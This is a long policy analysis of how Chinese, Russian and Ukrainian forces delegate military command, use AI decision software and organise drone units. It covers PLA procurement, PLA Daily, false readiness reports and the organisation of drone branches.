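Suppose a Chinese destroyer has orders to keep foreign warships away from a reef, and an American ship approaches. Under continued centralisation, the captain asks for instructions and may still be waiting when the ships are a few hundred metres apart. Under full adoption, he knows that Beijing wants to assert its claim without starting a war, and he has practised judging how far to go. Under stunted adoption, he is allowed to act on his own judgement but has little training in doing so, and he may ram the American ship because he thinks boldness will please his superiors.

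The middle outcome is therefore the most dangerous in peacetime, even though full adoption would make the PLA harder to fight. The RAND study warns that giving lower levels more power without improving their ability and discipline could produce "more aggressive and self-interested behavior". Full adoption could also make a crisis safer if captains understood the limits set by their government. Its main danger is that leaders may choose war because they trust their forces to win it.

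Stunted adoption would also bring more *skip-echelon command*, in which a senior headquarters directs units without going through the levels between. A general may send orders straight to a promising company because he wants it to act freely and expects its brigade commander to forbid that. Defense News, describing the same study, instead links the practice to continued centralisation. A general could use it for either purpose, since he could give the company a broad mission or detailed instructions.

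A general who bypasses a level of command saves time, but the bypassed headquarters still has troops in the same area. If he sends a drone platoon across a river at 06:00 without telling its brigade, and the brigade's guns fire through the same airspace at 06:05, the brigade may shoot down its own aircraft. If jamming cuts the platoon's link to the general, its normal superiors cannot take over because they do not know his orders.

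Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues recommend that Washington keep communication channels open with Chinese military leaders in case a unit acts without authority. These channels would be most needed in the stunted future, but they would also be least useful there, because the admiral who answers the call may not know what his captain has done or why.

### AI in place of trusted officers

A leadership that needs faster decisions but distrusts its officers might turn to software. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, looked for signs of this in more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests, then read a large subset themselves. Many of the requests were for small projects due within three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished systems.

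The requests cover decisions at every level. One was for help in planning responses to "major international and domestic events", and another was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues observe that such systems can centralise command as well as coordinate weapons.

*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same three researchers, explains why the PLA might want this software more than other armed forces do. China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. Few Chinese officers have fought in a war. Software that predicts an enemy's movements could make up for some of that inexperience, so the PLA "may be tempted" to use it as an alternative to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". The researchers warn that relying heavily on it could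 lead China to misread military and diplomatic signals.

The procurement records show convincingly that the PLA wants decision software, but not whether any of it works or has reached a headquarters. They also do not establish why the PLA wants it. The decision-support requests that the researchers quote specify what the software should do and do not mention distrust of officers. The United States is buying similar tools for commanders it trusts, because there is too much data for people to read.

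Better software could also make delegation easier. If the PLA gave a battalion commander a program that checked his plan for fuel shortages and friendly units in the line of fire, his superiors would have less reason to decide for him. A program that let a theatre headquarters steer 80 aircraft would have the opposite effect. Whether AI replaces Chinese officers or supports them therefore depends on which echelon receives the software and who may overrule it. Procurement records seldom show either.

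Both uses create new weaknesses. Wortzel expects greater dependence on automated decisions to expose the PLA to cyberattack and other enemy interference. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found that PLA decision-makers are beginning to recognise that adopting AI will be difficult and could create vulnerabilities for adversaries to exploit. The RAND study analysed more than 100 articles from 16 academic journals with PLA links.

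### What *PLA Daily* tells its readers

*PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, rejects the idea that machines could replace commanders. Lim, who studies Chinese politics at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 of its articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. He used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. In that subset, 45 articles from 2018 affirmed that a human commander has the last word when forces use AI, compared with 153 from 2025.

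Lim counted articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, by searching their full text for combinations of phrases such as "the commander decides". No person or automated classifier judged each article as a whole, so the method measures how often the newspaper uses such phrases and counts a passing slogan the same as a long argument.

Much of the increase also reflects growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share affirming the commander's authority rose from just under 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, while those affirming the commander's authority rose 3.4-fold. *PLA Daily* has steadily repeated its position as coverage has grown, but has not become much more insistent.

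Its reasoning would be familiar to a Western officer: software may sort data and draft options, but only a person can bear responsibility for war. Operational arguments outnumbered those about Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because defending the commander's role on professional grounds can also protect the officer corps from political interference.

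Lim treats articles in *PLA Daily* as evidence of the institution's public commitment, not of its sincerity, because nothing appears in the newspaper without authorisation. The articles cannot show what officers privately believe or how a headquarters behaves. The public commitment also does not refute the argument from procurement, since a commander can make the final decision while software selects the information he sees.

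### From purges to bad data

Lim's main argument is that purges make honest reporting dangerous, and that decision software would then work from false reports. Suppose an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has to report that a third of his vehicles do not work. Bad news could mark him as incompetent or disloyal, so he reports a smaller share. His own superior, who has the same fear, passes on the false figure, and it enters the database that the software uses to draw up plans.

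A computer does not remove the error, as a hypothetical example shows. Ten battalions have 30 amphibious vehicles each, of which 20 work, but every battalion reports 27 working. An attack needs 240 vehicles. The software adds up 270, finds the plan feasible and recommends it, but only 200 vehicles can leave the beach. If the battalions had made honest mistakes, some would have reported too many vehicles and others too few, and most of the errors would have cancelled out. Fear leads every battalion to overstate its number, so collecting more reports does not help.

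If officers fabricate the results of an exercise, developers may also train the next version of the software on them, and it will learn to treat failed plans as successful. Its recommendations will then look more objective to the leadership than a nervous officer's opinion, even though they rest on that officer's false report.

Lim has some evidence for the first part of this argument. In late 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and invented training results. The rules confirm that the leadership worries about false reports, but not that the purges caused them. Armies without purges have the same problem. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras described American officers who routinely certified training that their soldiers had not done. Purges probably strengthen the incentive, since a Chinese officer risks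 more than a poor evaluation, but nobody outside the PLA has measured by how much. The rest of the argument is a prediction about software whose use in Chinese headquarters remains unproven.

*PLA Daily* discusses AI data quality and data fabrication separately. Lim found some 340 articles connecting AI with training data or data quality, including a warning that skewed data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. The term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Lim tried several combinations of search terms but found no article saying that pressure on officers to misreport could corrupt the data behind military AI. The searches turned up only civilian fraud, enemy manipulation and technical faults.

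Lim offers two explanations for this silence. The editors may be unable to publish the point because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign, or the institution may not have noticed the problem. Open sources are not enough to determine which is right. Officers can discuss in classified reports what a newspaper may not print, so Lim goes too far in concluding that an army cannot address a problem it cannot name in its own press. But it is harder to train against a problem that only a few cleared officials may discuss, and battalion commanders will not learn about it from the military press.

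Systems that rely on sensors, such as programs that find ships in satellite images or submarines in sonar recordings, are less exposed to this problem because they do not need officers' readiness reports. Lim therefore applies his argument mainly to tools that use readiness, supply and personnel records, which are also the tools meant to make up for weak commanders. Bresnick and his colleagues point out, however, that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the images and radar signatures that sensor-based systems need for training. An enemy can also deceive these systems.

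Sensors could correct some false reports about things machines can count, such as vehicles and fuel. If each vehicle recorded its engine hours, headquarters could check the records against a battalion's claim that 27 were working. Sensors would help much less in judging whether a company can fight at night or whether its captain can be trusted with a decision, and delegation depends on those judgements.

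### Rulers who fear their officers

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge offers a general explanation for central control in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Rulers who fear a coup more than a foreign enemy promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training, centralise command and discourage officers from sharing information. These measures, which researchers call *coup-proofing*, make it harder for officers to organise against the ruler, but also for a tank battalion to coordinate with its artillery.

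Talmadge compared North and South Vietnam, and Iraq and Iran during their 1980–1988 war. Saddam Hussein kept tight control of the Iraqi army until 1986, when serious defeats frightened him more than his own officers did. He then gave selected units better training and their commanders more freedom, and these units won a series of offensives in 1988. South Vietnam's leaders constantly feared coups, and their divisions, with some exceptions, fought poorly. North Vietnam, like China, had commissars and a ruling party, but its forces fought better.

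North Vietnam and the PLA's own past both suggest that Party control alone does not rule out delegation. Small Wars Journal casts doubt on whether today's PLA ground forces can practise mission command, but it reports that the soldiers who fought in the Chinese Civil War and in Korea depended on disciplined initiative and improvisation. The Party controlled the army in both periods. Delegation seems to depend on how far leaders trust their officers and how urgently they need them to win.

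China fits Talmadge's theory in several respects. Heath (2025) argues in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* that the PLA remains focused on upholding Party rule, not on preparing for war. Xi has removed experienced commanders and left their posts vacant. But the official charges concern breaches of discipline and law, and Lim says it remains uncertain why Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were removed. Some analysts think the two generals disagreed with Xi about the pace of military reform. The purges alone therefore do not establish that Xi fears a coup.

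Talmadge's theory concerns human officers and may not apply to machines. A drone cannot join a conspiracy, build a following among the troops or refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler who fears a coup might therefore give machines freedom that he would deny his officers.

Machines would bring a ruler a different danger, because whoever controls their software controls them. A general plotting a coup normally needs hundreds of officers to join him or stand aside. If he commanded thousands of drones from one headquarters, he would need far fewer. A ruler who understood this would want to divide control of the machines among rivals or keep it himself, and either choice would make them less useful militarily. A ruler could therefore plausibly trust machines either more or less than officers, and the Chinese evidence does not yet favour either view. China's purchases could reflect a preference for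 machines over officers, but they could also reflect an ordinary wish to handle more data.

AI could also change how closely the Party watches its officers. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software that would monitor mobile phones and score people by the risk they posed to the PLA, though it was unclear whether those people were PLA personnel. If the Party could detect disloyalty early, it might feel safe giving commanders more freedom. But commanders who knew that software was scoring them might be too cautious to use that freedom.

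AI software could take over Chinese officers' decisions even if nobody orders them to obey it. A commander who rejects its plan and loses a battalion will have that choice on record, in an army where a political commissar keeps his file, while one who follows the plan and suffers the same loss can blame the computer. If commanders reason this way, they will approve whatever the software recommends, even if *PLA Daily* continues to report that the commander decides.

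## Russia and Ukraine: drone forces and the Soviet inheritance

China adopted the Soviet army's commissars, while Russia and Ukraine inherited most of the rest of its command system. Since 2022 the two countries have fought each other using that system, with drones on both sides. Their war provides the best combat evidence on who should control drones and the software that directs them, though much of that evidence consists of claims by the two armies.

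### What the Soviet army left behind

Soviet doctrine expected initiative mainly from generals. An army commander could choose where to attack, when to commit his reserves and when to change the plan. A battalion commander received detailed orders and carried them out using practised drills, with tables that gave the width of his attack and the number of shells to fire. *The Russian Way of War* (2016), by Lester Grau and Charles Bartles, describes a Russian army that still relied heavily on such drills.

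This made sense for a country that expected to fight with short-service conscripts and lose units quickly. If every battalion behaves predictably, a general can calculate what ten of them will do and replace one with another. But most Soviet sergeants were conscripts with a few months of extra training, so lieutenants did work that experienced sergeants do in Western armies. When a lieutenant died, his platoon often had nobody ready to take over.

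Drones fit this system badly. A crew of two or three soldiers sees the target, and someone junior has to decide within minutes whether to use a drone on it. The crew is also the first to notice when the enemy changes its jamming.

Ukraine began moving away from Soviet methods after 2014, with help from Western instructors, but old habits survived. Kyiv Independent's *Syrskyi's flawed, unfinished corps system key for Ukraine's front-line stability* (2026) describes how Ukrainian brigades spent most of the war under temporary headquarters whose commanders ran a sector but were not responsible for the brigades in it. Generals compensated by micromanaging, and Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, sometimes issued orders about a single position or platoon.

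Brigade commanders who lost a position often did not report it because they feared that a superior would order them to retake it with infantry they did not have, or would have them investigated or court-martialled. The neighbouring brigade could then find Russian soldiers behind it. Lim's warning about fear and false reports in China is mostly a prediction, but in Ukraine the same fear has already kept defenders from learning about gaps in the front line.

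### Russia's large system and its small tools

For about two decades Russia's defence ministry tried to build one automated system linking every sensor, headquarters and weapon. Little of it reached the front, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The ministry wrote technical standards and replaced Microsoft Windows with Astra Linux, a Russian operating system. The ministry's tactical control system appeared in a 2016 exercise and was in production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable, it worked poorly under jamming, and units adopted it unevenly. CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The state institutes responsible were used to building hardware such as missiles, and they still collected users' requirements on paper questionnaires.

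Russian soldiers instead used apps they could download themselves. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a hiking app, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. The army controlled neither app. In 2024 the Russian authorities banned Discord, which abruptly cut the networks that drone crews had improvised, although many crews kept using it through private connections. In early 2025 a doctored copy of AlpineQuest spread among the troops and sent out their locations and files.

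Volunteers and civilian engineers began writing replacements. The best documented is Glaz/Groza. Its developer is unknown, but CSIS places it among these civilian projects. A drone operator puts the crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz, which runs on the drone's controller, works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the gun. An officer then passes the result to the battery. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the spot and Groza corrects the aim. According to CSIS, this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

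In Alberts and Hayes's framework, Glaz/Groza changed who talks to whom and who knows what, but did not formally change who may decide. A general can still choose every target, but doing so now delays a process that would otherwise take minutes, so he has to justify the delay.

Svod, which Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced in August 2025, is the ministry's own system rather than a volunteer project. It is meant to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield, with field trials from that autumn. CSIS could not establish whether it is new or a reworked version of an earlier failed system. The ministry has also narrowed its goal from a single system for everything to one for managing drones, which carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions, according to a Russian officer.

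### Rubicon and the return of central control

Until 2024 most Russian drone units were informal. Soldiers who were officially snipers or drivers flew drones that volunteers had bought, and their commanders tolerated it. *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* (Stepanenko, 2024) relays Russian claims that some companies had 20 assault infantrymen and 70 drone operators, signallers and evacuation specialists. The Russian defence ministry wanted equal equipment and training along the front, and more men for assaults.

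The Russian defence ministry also wanted control over semi-independent units. In 2023 it tried to bring the Wagner mercenary group under contract, and Wagner mutinied, so the later campaign against such units partly fits the coup-proofing pattern. Informal status was also dangerous for the drone operators themselves. In September 2024 two well-known operators, Dmitry Lysakovsky and Sergey Gritsai, died in a frontal assault. Their commander had reportedly disbanded their unit and sent them there for criticising him.

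Belousov founded the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies on 2 August 2024. It combined research, procurement, tactics, instructor training and combat units in one organisation. FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) reports that Rubicon pays its soldiers about as much as special forces, receives drones directly from manufacturers and tells those manufacturers what to fix. Rubicon grew quickly and could take crews from ordinary regiments.

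| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Personnel** | About 1,450 | About 5,000 |
| **Authorised strength** | 2,500 | 9,000 |
| **Combat units** | 8 detachments | 17 detachments, 2 battalions and 6 companies |
| **Authorised size of a standard detachment** | 149 | 474 |

Six of Rubicon's first eight detachments each served one of the groups of forces, the regional headquarters that run Russia's sections of the front. The other two answered to the joint headquarters above them. Rubicon detachments helped Russia retake the Ukrainian-held part of Kursk province in early 2025 by attacking supply routes. In the CNN report *Russia’s drone revolution heaps pressure on Ukrainian defenses*, Lister and Gak present the Rubicon centre as an example of the Russian military dropping its rigid habits.

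Russia's defence ministry then set up a headquarters for a new branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, on 1 March 2025. The branch's deputy commander announced in November that it officially existed. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the branch is almost certainly meant to centralise command and oversight, absorb ad hoc units and standardise tactics.

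Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025. In April 2026, Syrskyi, citing Ukrainian intelligence, put the number at 101,000, with a goal of 165,500 by the end of the year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces size to 165,500*. Parfonov (2026), in *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization*, reports that Russian planning documents provide for nearly 210,000 people in 977 units. The documents also show a shortfall of 77.7 billion roubles, about $900 million. Russia is also missing its monthly recruitment quotas, so the planned sizes shouldn't be read as forecasts.

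Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces are only partly centralised. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), which relays a Polish analyst's research, lists eight drone brigades with a known chain of command. Six belong to a military district or the airborne forces and fight under a regional grouping, and two are in the supreme commander's reserve. The new branch therefore supplies most of its brigades but does not direct their daily battles.

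| Function | Who holds it in Russia |
|---|---|
| **Doctrine and tactics** | The branch headquarters and Rubicon |
| **Buying drones** | A defence ministry directorate signs the contracts, and the branch headquarters collects requests and plans purchases |
| **Training** | Mostly central, with courses at 32 universities, though volunteer drone schools survive |
| **Everyday combat** | Drone units inside armies, divisions, brigades and regiments |
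| **Priority sectors** | Rubicon detachments and reserve brigades that senior headquarters move around |

The branch has changed leaders as it has grown. Defence24's *Putin's last chance?* reports that Colonel General Denis Lyamin took over from a lieutenant colonel on 5 August 2026. The difference in rank suggests that the Kremlin now expects much more of the branch. Rubicon's future is less certain. Its former commander left to lead the 50th "Varyag" brigade, one of the two in reserve, and took about 600 people with him.

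The ministry also records how each pilot performs. In a video it released in August 2025, officers showed Belousov software that links drone footage to the pilot's personal number and stores it to train AI models. Footage makes it harder to invent a strike, though it cannot show whether a company still holds its trench. CSIS thinks the software removes the chance to falsify results, but that is too strong a claim about a system known mainly from a propaganda film.

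### How Ukraine buys drones and rewards crews

Ukrainian units started with more freedom to equip themselves. Brigades raised money from the public, bought commercial drones, modified them in their own workshops and dealt directly with small manufacturers. From 2025 the defence ministry also gave brigades money to buy drones. A crew that met a new kind of jamming could ask for a different radio without waiting for a national contract. Funding was unequal, however, because a famous brigade with a good media team could raise far more than an obscure one.

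Software moved in the opposite direction, from volunteers to the state. Delta, a battlefield system, grew out of volunteers' work and combines drone video, sensor data and reports on one map. The ministry made it mandatory for all units in August 2025, according to *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War. Earlier in 2025, Russian military scholars wrote that Delta and similar systems put Ukraine one and a half to two years ahead of Russia. But a shared map helps neighbouring brigades only if they enter accurate information, and a commander who fears a court martial can leave a lost position marked as held.

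Under the points scheme, crews decide how to find their targets, while the government in Kyiv influences which targets they pursue by setting the points for each type. A crew uploads video of a hit, officials check it, and the unit receives points that it can spend on drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1. In spring 2025, a unit earned 40 points for destroying a tank, 20 for damaging one and six for killing a soldier. The government later doubled the reward for killing a soldier to 12 points, which made targeting infantry more attractive to units everywhere without an order to any brigade.

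A points list has the same weakness as a drone's list of permitted targets, because it covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. A brigade commander may want a crew to watch an empty tree line all night in case infiltrators cross it. If nobody comes, the crew earns nothing even though it did its job, while a crew that went looking for a tank may have earned 40 points. Units on active sectors also earn more than units on quiet ones, so the quiet sectors will be short of drones if the enemy attacks there next. The state can correct for this by supplying some drones regardless of points.

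Counts of confirmed strikes are useful for allocating drones but less useful for judging how a war is going. *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, claimed 20,002 Russian casualties for his units in November 2026, up from 13,468 in September, and said that Delta had verified them. Delta belongs to the same armed forces that made the claim, and the count does not measure how much ground the strikes saved.

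### Ukraine's drone branch and its new corps

Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in June 2024, more than a year before Russia. The branch's first commander, Vadym Sukharevsky, promised not to take existing drone units from brigades, saying that would be "destructive". The branch then grew through the Drone Line project, which expanded five drone regiments and brigades from late 2024. According to FPRI, these units took many of the best pilots from the front-line brigades, which weakened those brigades at least for a time. Rubicon did the same to Russian regiments.

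Most Ukrainian drone strikes still come from outside the branch. In February 2026 Syrskyi claimed more than 105,200 targets hit, a quarter of them by the branch. By then the branch had five brigades, nine regiments and twelve separate battalions, while every brigade in the armed forces had its own drone battalion.

The corps reform, announced in February 2025, added the missing level of command between the brigades and the general staff. A corps commander keeps the same brigades permanently, so he has a reason to preserve them, train them and learn what each can do. *Ukraine's Military Transitioning to Corps-Based Command Structure* (Parfonov, 2025) describes corps of five to seven brigades and 60,000 to 80,000 troops, each under one of four regional commands. The Kyiv Independent counted 18 corps by early 2026 and reported that each usually had three to six brigades.

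Most corps did not command all their own brigades, because moving a brigade under constant drone surveillance can open a gap for the enemy. The 30th Marine Corps, for example, was supposed to defend Kherson while its main brigades were scattered across Donetsk and Luhansk, according to Babel's *The corps reform of the Ukrainian army*. The reform's second stage began in February 2026. It moves brigades to their own corps and turns some corps' drone battalions into regiments, according to ArmyInform's *Second Stage of Corps Reform Underway in the AFU* (2026).

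The corps' results vary widely. The Third Army Corps, one of the few to gather all its brigades, says it has stabilised a 150-kilometre front (Zakharchenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Third Army Corps Says It Halted Russian Advances*). In late 2025 the Khartiia corps planned and led a counterattack that drove Russian troops out of most of Kupiansk, which was outside the corps' own sector. But Syrskyi dismissed the commanders of two other corps in September 2025 after Russian advances, and some corps have worked much like the temporary headquarters they replaced. He also used skip-echelon command, sending newly formed assault units that reported directly to him to the south. These units retook villages while the defence lines of ordinary brigades nearby were giving way.

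### Who owns the drones at each depth

Regiments of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces usually support the ground forces without taking orders from the corps commander responsible for the sector. FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) reports that this causes friction and that the Russian army has similar arguments. Suppose a Ukrainian brigade holds eight kilometres of front, and a drone regiment flies over the same ground to attack trucks 12 kilometres behind the Russian line. The brigade commander is answerable for his part of the front and knows where his patrols are and when his jammers will be on. Tonight he would rather have the drones protect a withdrawal. The regiment's colonel, however, knows that the trucks supply guns firing at three brigades.

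Russian headquarters tried to settle the matter by dividing the battlefield into zones. In summer 2025 the 2nd Combined Arms Army, which held 32 kilometres of front, adopted zones in place of a system in which each regiment's drones covered that regiment's own area. The 6th Combined Arms Army drew its zones differently, and Ukraine's Drone Line used another arrangement. Zone distances are measured from the enemy's forward troops.

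| Force | Nearest zone | Middle zone | Deepest zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russian 2nd Army** | 0–5 km, ten sectors, 165 people | 5–10 km, eight sectors, 293 people, mostly from special forces, reconnaissance and artillery units | Beyond 10 km, Rubicon |
| **Russian 6th Army** | 0–5 km, at least 100 crews | 0–25 km, up to 60 crews | 25–35 km, eight crews |
| **Ukraine's Drone Line** | Up to about 10 km, brigades' own drones | Out to 15 km, Drone Line regiments and brigades | Not part of the project |

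The 2nd Army's zones meet at a line, so when a truck crosses it, another crew becomes responsible for attacking it. The 6th Army's zones overlap, which suits moving targets but requires crews to agree on who will attack. The 6th Army also divided the work by type of target. The nearest crews were responsible for troops and vehicles, and the next nearest for antennas, artillery and supply routes.

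The regional headquarters above the 2nd Army, the Center Group of Forces, adopted the idea along its whole front, with 60 sectors in the first two zones and 22 in a third. Within months it redrew them, leaving 54 and 12. It also set a limit of 4,000 a day on its use of small first-person-view attack drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera. By autumn it had about 1,700 drone crews of all types, so the limit came to fewer than three such drones a day per crew. The headquarters excluded the naval infantry brigades fighting in its area from the scheme, so the map did not show every crew flying drones there.

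Ground commanders have the stronger case for controlling drones close to the front, where their infantry depends on the drones minute by minute and the worst accidents involve friendly troops and friendly jamming. Farther back, a target affects several brigades, long-range drones are scarcer, and their crews are more specialised, which favours control by a corps or a higher headquarters. A separate chain of command also protects specialists, because a ground commander with complete authority over drone crews can use them as infantry, as Lysakovsky and Gritsai's commander did.

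Both armies are moving towards drone units at every level, with a central reserve for important sectors. In October 2026, according to Glavcom's *У складі Сухопутних військ ЗСУ створено Дронові сили*, Ukraine's Ground Forces announced their own drone directorate, with a drone company in each battalion, a drone battalion in each brigade and a drone regiment in each corps. Its head said it would not compete with the separate drone branch. UA.News' *The 59th Assault Brigade will be returned to the Ukrainian Armed Forces* reports a plan to move an infantry brigade from that branch into the corps under which it already fights. Russia plans drone companies, battalions, regiments and brigades at successive levels. These changes do not settle whether the United States should have a separate drone command, but neither army has found that one organisation can handle drone operations at every depth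 of the battlefield.

### What the drones decide for themselves

Most drones in this war depend on a human pilot. CSIS describes Russian crews as relying on "human-centric control with limited autonomy" and contending with incompatible radios and crowded frequencies. The autonomy both sides use is mainly *terminal guidance*, which covers the last part of an attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and software follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into it, even if jamming or terrain cuts the signal for the final few hundred metres. A person has chosen the target, and the software controls the drone for only a few seconds over a tiny area. The drone can still hit the wrong thing if, for example, a bus passes in front of the target.

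Drones on both sides have also reportedly chosen their own targets or been able to do so. New Scientist reported in October 2023 that a Ukrainian company said its Saker Scout drones had carried out such attacks on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence, which had examined the electronics of Russia's V2U drone, said it could search for and select targets with AI. The first claim comes from the drone's manufacturer and the second from Russia's enemy. A camera and a fast processor are evidence of what a drone might be able to do, but not of which decisions its crew left to it on a particular flight.

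Russian specialists rate their own computer vision at levels 6 to 9 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, and their software for reading text at levels 1 to 3. Level 6 is a prototype tested in realistic conditions and level 9 is a system proven in use, so the range for computer vision includes both experiments and working weapons. That rating applies only to recognising objects, not to permission to attack them. The low rating for text matters in headquarters because Russian commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time on documents.

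Fibre-optic drones weaken the argument that armies must let machines choose targets because of jamming. These drones trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, and jammers cannot affect it. The 2nd Army allotted 560 drones a day to its middle zone, of which 111 used fibre. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but it lets the pilot control the drone until impact.

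### Whether decentralisation explains Ukraine's success

The popular explanation is that Ukraine's loosely controlled units out-think a rigid Russian hierarchy. Jamestown's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia’s Drone Centralization* (2026) makes a careful version of this case, arguing that Russia can mobilise resources quickly but struggles to keep innovating, and that its central structure gives Ukraine critical points to attack.

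According to FPRI, Russia narrowed Ukraine's drone lead in 2025 by expanding elite units and organising drones by depth. It did this despite centralising its drone units, a change that Stepanenko had forecast might make them less effective. Rubicon's attacks on supply routes helped Russia take most of Pokrovsk, but no breakthrough followed.

The advantage then moved back to Ukraine. ISW calculates that Russian forces gained 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, excluding areas they had only infiltrated, compared with 9.76 in the same months of 2025. Meanwhile, Ukraine had become more tightly organised. It had created corps, made Delta compulsory and paid for more long-range strikes with what Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (2026) calls "a surge of state procurement". If decentralisation alone had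 driven Ukraine's success, these changes should have reduced it.

Other causes were at work at the same time, and ISW itself rejects any single one.

- **Foreign support.** SpaceX blocked Russian users from its Starlink satellite service, and Ukraine received the American-made Hornet, a cheap attack drone with a range of 150 kilometres. Russia has had Chinese, Iranian and North Korean help, but CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* finds that it absorbs familiar equipment much more easily than help that requires it to reorganise.
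- **Numbers.** Russia's reported monthly casualties have exceeded its recruitment since December 2025. Ukraine is short of soldiers too, and many of its failures in the south came from undermanned brigades.
- **Adaptation.** From August 2025 Ukraine hunted Rubicon's operators, while Rubicon lowered its entry standards in order to grow.
- **Terrain.** Cities such as Kostiantynivka give defenders cellars and rubble, and the open fields around Huliaipole give them little beyond tree lines. A corps that holds one may not be better led than a corps that loses the other.

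ISW bases its rates of advance on geolocated footage, so they are more reliable than either army's kill counts. The casualty and recruitment figures come largely from Ukrainian and Western officials.

Comparing Ukrainian units with one another is more useful than comparing the two countries. Ukraine's strong and weak corps have the same formal powers, but those powers were not enough for the weak corps, which lack money and their superiors' trust. The strong corps grew out of wealthy brigades with experienced officers. At Dobropillia in August 2025, Ukraine stopped a deep Russian infiltration partly by bringing in the headquarters of the 1st Azov Corps to command brigades it had never led before. Assault regiments and drone units also arrived, so the success cannot be attributed to the extra headquarters alone.

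FPRI finds that Ukraine has usually innovated first, while Russia has copied what worked and often spread it more effectively. We would expect this if local units are good at finding ideas and central organisations are good at reproducing them. Brovdi also complains that Russia is copying Ukraine's drone forces in Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026).

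Even that has important exceptions. Rubicon, which the defence ministry created, was among the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale and to cut off front-line troops by attacking roads far behind them. Ukraine spent the spring of 2026 doing the same to Russian supply routes, at distances of more than 100 kilometres. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike Russian elite 'Rubicon' drone unit deployment site* reports that, in September, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said Russia had pulled Rubicon units out of northern Donetsk after heavy losses. The claim comes from the corps that was fighting them, and such losses would reflect Ukrainian targeting as much as Russian command.

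## Organising units, headquarters and authority

Russia and Ukraine each created a separate drone branch, but most of their drone crews serve in ordinary brigades and regiments. The United States is planning a separate drone command, while its Army issues drones to ordinary divisions. These choices determine who buys the lieutenant's drones, who trains her platoon's pilots and which order takes priority when two headquarters want the same drone.

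### Where drones belong

An armed force can place autonomous systems in a separate command, in specialist units that it lends to others, or in ordinary units as equipment.

A separate drone command should reduce waste and neglect. Services that each develop their own drones may pay for the same work several times, and the pilots and tank officers who control promotions may treat drone crews as second-rate. The Cipher Brief compares the American plan with Space Command and Cyber Command, which Washington set up when the services' separate efforts overlapped or left gaps. The comparison works better for large drones than for small ones, because soldiers in an infantry company may fly dozens of small drones a day, while satellites are never owned at that level. Mark Cancian of CSIS, cited by the Russian site Newsinfo, notes that "drone" covers both a $500 quadcopter and a $150 million reconnaissance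 aircraft. He therefore thinks the command's powers will be hard to define, and he expects friction with the services.

Specialist units concentrate scarce skills and can move wherever a higher headquarters needs them, but they are easy to disband. In January 2026 the U.S. Army formed an experimental drone battalion from about 600 soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Europe, according to GovCon Wire's *Army Drone Battalion to Refocus on Airborne Infantry Role* (2026). Military Times reported that the battalion's job was to learn from dedicated drone forces such as Ukraine's and pass the lessons on. By August the Army's acting chief of staff, Gen. Christopher LaNeve, had ordered it to return to airborne infantry after one more exercise.

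Senators asked for the data and analysis behind the decision (Fortune, 2026), which they called a "worrying signal" in a letter published by Senator Shaheen's office. The Army's chief technology officer replied that the battalion was always meant to be temporary, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates LaNeve to Lead Army Amid Autonomous Systems Push*. Even if that is so, the brigade had to do without 600 infantrymen during the experiment. If an army builds drone units out of existing ones without adding people, commanders will keep wanting their soldiers back.

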